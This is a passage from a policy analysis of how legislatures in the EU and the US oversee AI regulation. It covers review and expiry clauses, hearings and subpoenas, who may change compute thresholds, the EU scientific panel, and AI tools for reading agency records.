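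Neither committee can block a regulation. Either chamber can vote to annul most regulations within 40 days, but members cannot amend the text, and the House of Commons last annulled a regulation in 1979. The committees are also made up of generalists and have small staffs. They can see when a department has not explained its choice of a number, but they would struggle to say which number would be better.

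### Reports, reviews and expiry dates

Reporting duties take legislators very little work, because a date in the statute triggers the report and the agency prepares it. Missing reports are also easy to notice if someone publishes the dates. California's online list shows the due date and filing date of each agency report. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* already lists the Department of Technology's advice on the definition of a frontier model as due every January until 2039, with no end date.

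Legislators have more trouble using reports than getting them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) lists every review clause in the EU laws adopted between January 2022 and September 2024. It has published such checklists since 2014 to help Parliament track whether the Commission meets its reporting duties. But even a report delivered on time may go unread. Reports on AI also leave a particular gap, because agencies learn mainly from the developers a law already covers. A yearly summary of incidents can show that covered models cause problems, but not that the law's threshold excludes dangerous ones.

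Review clauses require an agency to make judgements as well as report facts. Under the AI Act, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices, and the 2024 text requires a full evaluation by August 2029. But the bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material came from legislators reacting to a scandal, not from the Commission's review. Because the agency is assessing a law that it helped write and that gives it power, legislators should expect it to be better at identifying powers it lacks than powers it doesn't need.

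An expiry clause puts more pressure on legislators if the law or power ends unless they act, but some clauses renew the power by default. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Article 97 of the AI Act lasts five years from August 2024, then renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on how it has used the power nine months before the end, which gives legislators about six months to decide. Under the ten-year limit that the Foundation for American Innovation proposed for delegations by Congress, both the rules and the agency's discretion would lapse if Congress did nothing.

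An expiry date guarantees that legislators will look at a law again, but not that they will do so carefully. The EU's August 2026 deadline was a start date, but it had a similar effect on negotiators, who finished on time and added provisions that nobody had studied. If a frontier AI law were about to expire, companies that wanted it weaker could wait, because its supporters would have to accept changes to save any of it.

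### Hearings, subpoenas and closed briefings

A committee can ask about anything at a hearing, including matters that no report covers. The chair normally decides whether to hold one and whom to invite. Witnesses answer in public, where rivals and evaluators can correct them. Hearings mainly require time and preparation from members, and a member with a few minutes for questions and no technical staff will struggle to challenge a prepared answer about model evaluations.

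Agency witnesses also have a reason to be cautious. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the ninety-year-old rule that let Congress protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo recounts. The ruling matters less for the federal AI testing centre, whose leaders never had that protection, than for any independent AI regulator Congress might create. The president could dismiss that regulator's head for contradicting the White House at a hearing.

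A subpoena, which orders a witness to attend or hand over documents, is the strongest tool for closing an information gap because it can reach the companies that hold the evidence. The majority usually controls subpoenas, and enforcement is slow. A chamber can vote to hold a person in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department has usually declined to prosecute officials who withheld information on the president's instructions. Companies have less protection than officials, though they can delay their answer for months by going to court. Members also have to know what to ask for, and they cannot demand a particular test result if they do not know that someone ran the test.

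The European Parliament has weaker powers to make companies answer questions. It can set up a committee of inquiry into how EU law is applied, but it cannot punish a company executive who refuses to appear. In 2024 it withdrew the access badges of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined invitations to discuss working conditions in its warehouses. A frontier developer might accept losing its badges to avoid questions about an incident.

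Closed briefings give members details that hearings and published reports do not. They depend on an agency or company being willing to talk, and that organisation chooses the content. Members are not allowed to repeat classified material in public, so they cannot ask an outside expert whether it makes sense, and many of their staff may lack the clearance to attend. Briefings are therefore most useful to legislators who already know enough to ask good questions.

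### Who may change a compute threshold

Better training methods can make any compute threshold obsolete. The EU, the two American states and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all foresaw this, but they differ on who can change the threshold.

| Law and threshold | Who holds the evidence | Who decides | How legislators can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | Developers, who must notify the Commission, and the AI Office, which can request documents | The Commission, up or down | Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period |
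| California's SB 53, 10^26 | Developers | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Pass no bill |
| New York's RAISE Act, 10^26 | Developers, and the state's new AI office once they register and report | The Legislature, after yearly advice from that office | Pass no bill |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), 10^26 | Developers and private verifiers | The Under Secretary, up only | Pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto |

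The EU's threshold allows exceptions in both directions. Article 51 of the AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, using criteria that include the quality of the training data, benchmark results and how many businesses use the model. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

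The Commission must publish a list of the models that have this status, so anyone can see which ones the extra duties cover. Parliament cannot veto individual designations, because they are not delegated acts. This division lets officials deal quickly with a single dangerous model that used little computation, while legislators keep a say over the general rule.

To change the general rule, the Commission adopts a delegated act under Article 51(3). The Act requires this when necessary to keep the thresholds up to date, for instance because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. If the Commission decided to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, it would consult experts chosen by national governments, adopt the act and send it to Parliament and the Council. At least 361 of the 720 members of Parliament would have to vote against it to stop it. Members who preferred 3 × 10^25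 could not substitute that number. They could only vote to keep 10^25 and hope that the Commission made a better proposal. To find out which models on the public list would lose their status, they would need the AI Office or the developers to tell them how much computation each model used.

Lowering the threshold would produce more complaints and be harder to support with evidence, because the Commission would need to know about models below the existing threshold. Most developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained their models and give the AI Office those documents on request. Developers who release a model openly, with its weights and architecture, are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore know least about models that anyone can download and modify.

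The Commission can also affect which models the rules cover without changing the threshold. Article 53(5) lets it adopt delegated acts on how developers measure and calculate the training figures they report, which would make those figures easier to compare and verify. A method that counted more of the computation spent on preparatory work would raise a developer's total. Parliament could object to such an act, but its members would find a counting method much harder to explain to colleagues than a threshold.

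The four designs differ most in what happens when legislators pay no attention. In the EU, the Commission's choice stands. In California and New York, the threshold stays where it is, however much the technology changes. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, increases would go through and nobody could lower the threshold. Since legislators block only about one delegated act in a hundred, the default will usually matter more than the power to override it. The House bill would delay any increase until at least 180 days after the Under Secretary published the final rule. That is usually long enough for both chambers to pass a resolution of disapproval, but the president would still have to sign it.

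### The EU's scientific panel and Parliament's monitoring group

The European Food Safety Authority published the number that members of Parliament used in the nanoparticle dispute. The closest equivalent for AI is the scientific panel of independent experts that Article 68 of the AI Act creates. The Commission selects the experts and advertised for 60 in 2025. They must be independent of every AI developer, may not take instructions from anyone and must publish declarations of interests. They help the AI Office develop tests and advise it on which models have systemic risk, so they are best placed to judge whether a compute threshold is out of date.

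The panel can also issue a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It gets its evidence from its members' own research, from public sources and from the AI Office. If it needs information that only a developer has, it can ask the Commission to request it, and the Commission may refuse.

Alerts go to the AI Office. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each national government, receives the governments' opinions on the alerts and gives the Commission its own. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act gives Parliament no regular seat on the Board, though the Board can invite other EU bodies to particular meetings. National governments may also call on the panel's experts for help with enforcement, possibly for a fee, but the Act gives Parliament no similar right.

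The Council and Parliament, which can each veto a new threshold, would therefore start with different information. Governments in the Council could ask their own representatives on the Board what the experts had advised, though those officials may not share everything with the colleagues who handle Council negotiations. Parliament would have to ask the Commission, whose act it was considering blocking.

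Parliament has tried to make up for this with a working group of members from its internal market and civil liberties committees, which monitors how the Commission applies the AI Act. Its co-chairs are Brando Benifei, an Italian member who helped negotiate the original law, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member who worked on the 2026 amendments for the civil liberties committee. The group hears from AI Office officials, national authorities, companies and civil society groups. Members who follow the subject continuously can spot changes between briefings, which is hard at an occasional hearing, and can use what they learn when negotiating amendments.

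The group depends on people choosing to talk to it, because the AI Act does not mention it and so gives it no right to see the panel's alerts, developers' incident reports or the AI Office's test results. Parliament could reduce this information gap by asking for a right to receive the panel's general advice, with developers' secrets removed, whenever the Commission proposes to change a threshold. Members could then compare the panel's number with the Commission's, as they compared 10% with 50% for nanoparticles.

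### AI tools for reading agency records

Oversight is difficult partly because agency documents are long and hard to understand, and AI systems may help with both problems. Caputo proposes that Congress, courts and the public use AI to question agency records directly. Such a system could translate technical passages into ordinary language and find the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. A committee staffer could ask questions that would take a team weeks to answer by hand, such as which passages in a long rulemaking record support a new threshold, whether the agency answered the main criticisms, and what would change if algorithms improved twice as fast as the agency assumed.

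Agencies are adopting AI too, and reported more than 3,600 uses of it in their latest inventory. Caputo therefore wants each agency to keep a file on every AI system that contributes to a decision, recording the system's purpose, test results and versions. An agency that changed a system enough to alter the rule the system applies would have to go through a new public procedure. Courts would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had properly audited their systems. Without such files, legislators might use one AI system to check the work of another and not know how reliable either was.

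Caputo thinks current systems could support the basic version, provided agencies and their overseers test them in each field and keep legal safeguards. AI safety law poses a further problem because the strongest models come from the companies that the rules cover. A committee might therefore rely on a developer's product to summarise a dispute about that developer. Staff could reduce the risk by putting the same question to models from competing companies and checking the cited passages themselves. They would still need some expertise to recognise a summary that quoted every passage correctly but was misleading.

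If a developer gives an agency its test results in confidence and the agency leaves them out of the public file, an AI system or any other tool that searches the file will find only the agency's description of them.

A more basic objection is that legislators often lack the will to oversee rather than the means. McCubbins and Schwartz thought members avoided routine inspection because it earned them little credit, and being able to read records faster does not change that. Caputo partly accepts this point, treating comprehension as a condition for accountability, not as accountability itself. Software can ease some of the obstacles Kaeding lists by shortening the time a member needs to understand a delegated act and making up for a small staff. It cannot assemble 361 votes or give members a reason to use their influence on a counting method that voters are unlikely to have heard of.

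Saving time can still change behaviour at the margin, since some members would look into a rule if it took an hour instead of a week. The effect on outsiders may be larger. A nonprofit with three employees could use the same tools to check every new AI rule and send legislators a short complaint with page references, which is the kind of oversight members already prefer. That might partly correct the imbalance in which companies complain about strict rules and few people notice lenient ones. But nonprofits can check only what agencies publish, and the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to regulators under the state laws and the federal bill are confidential.
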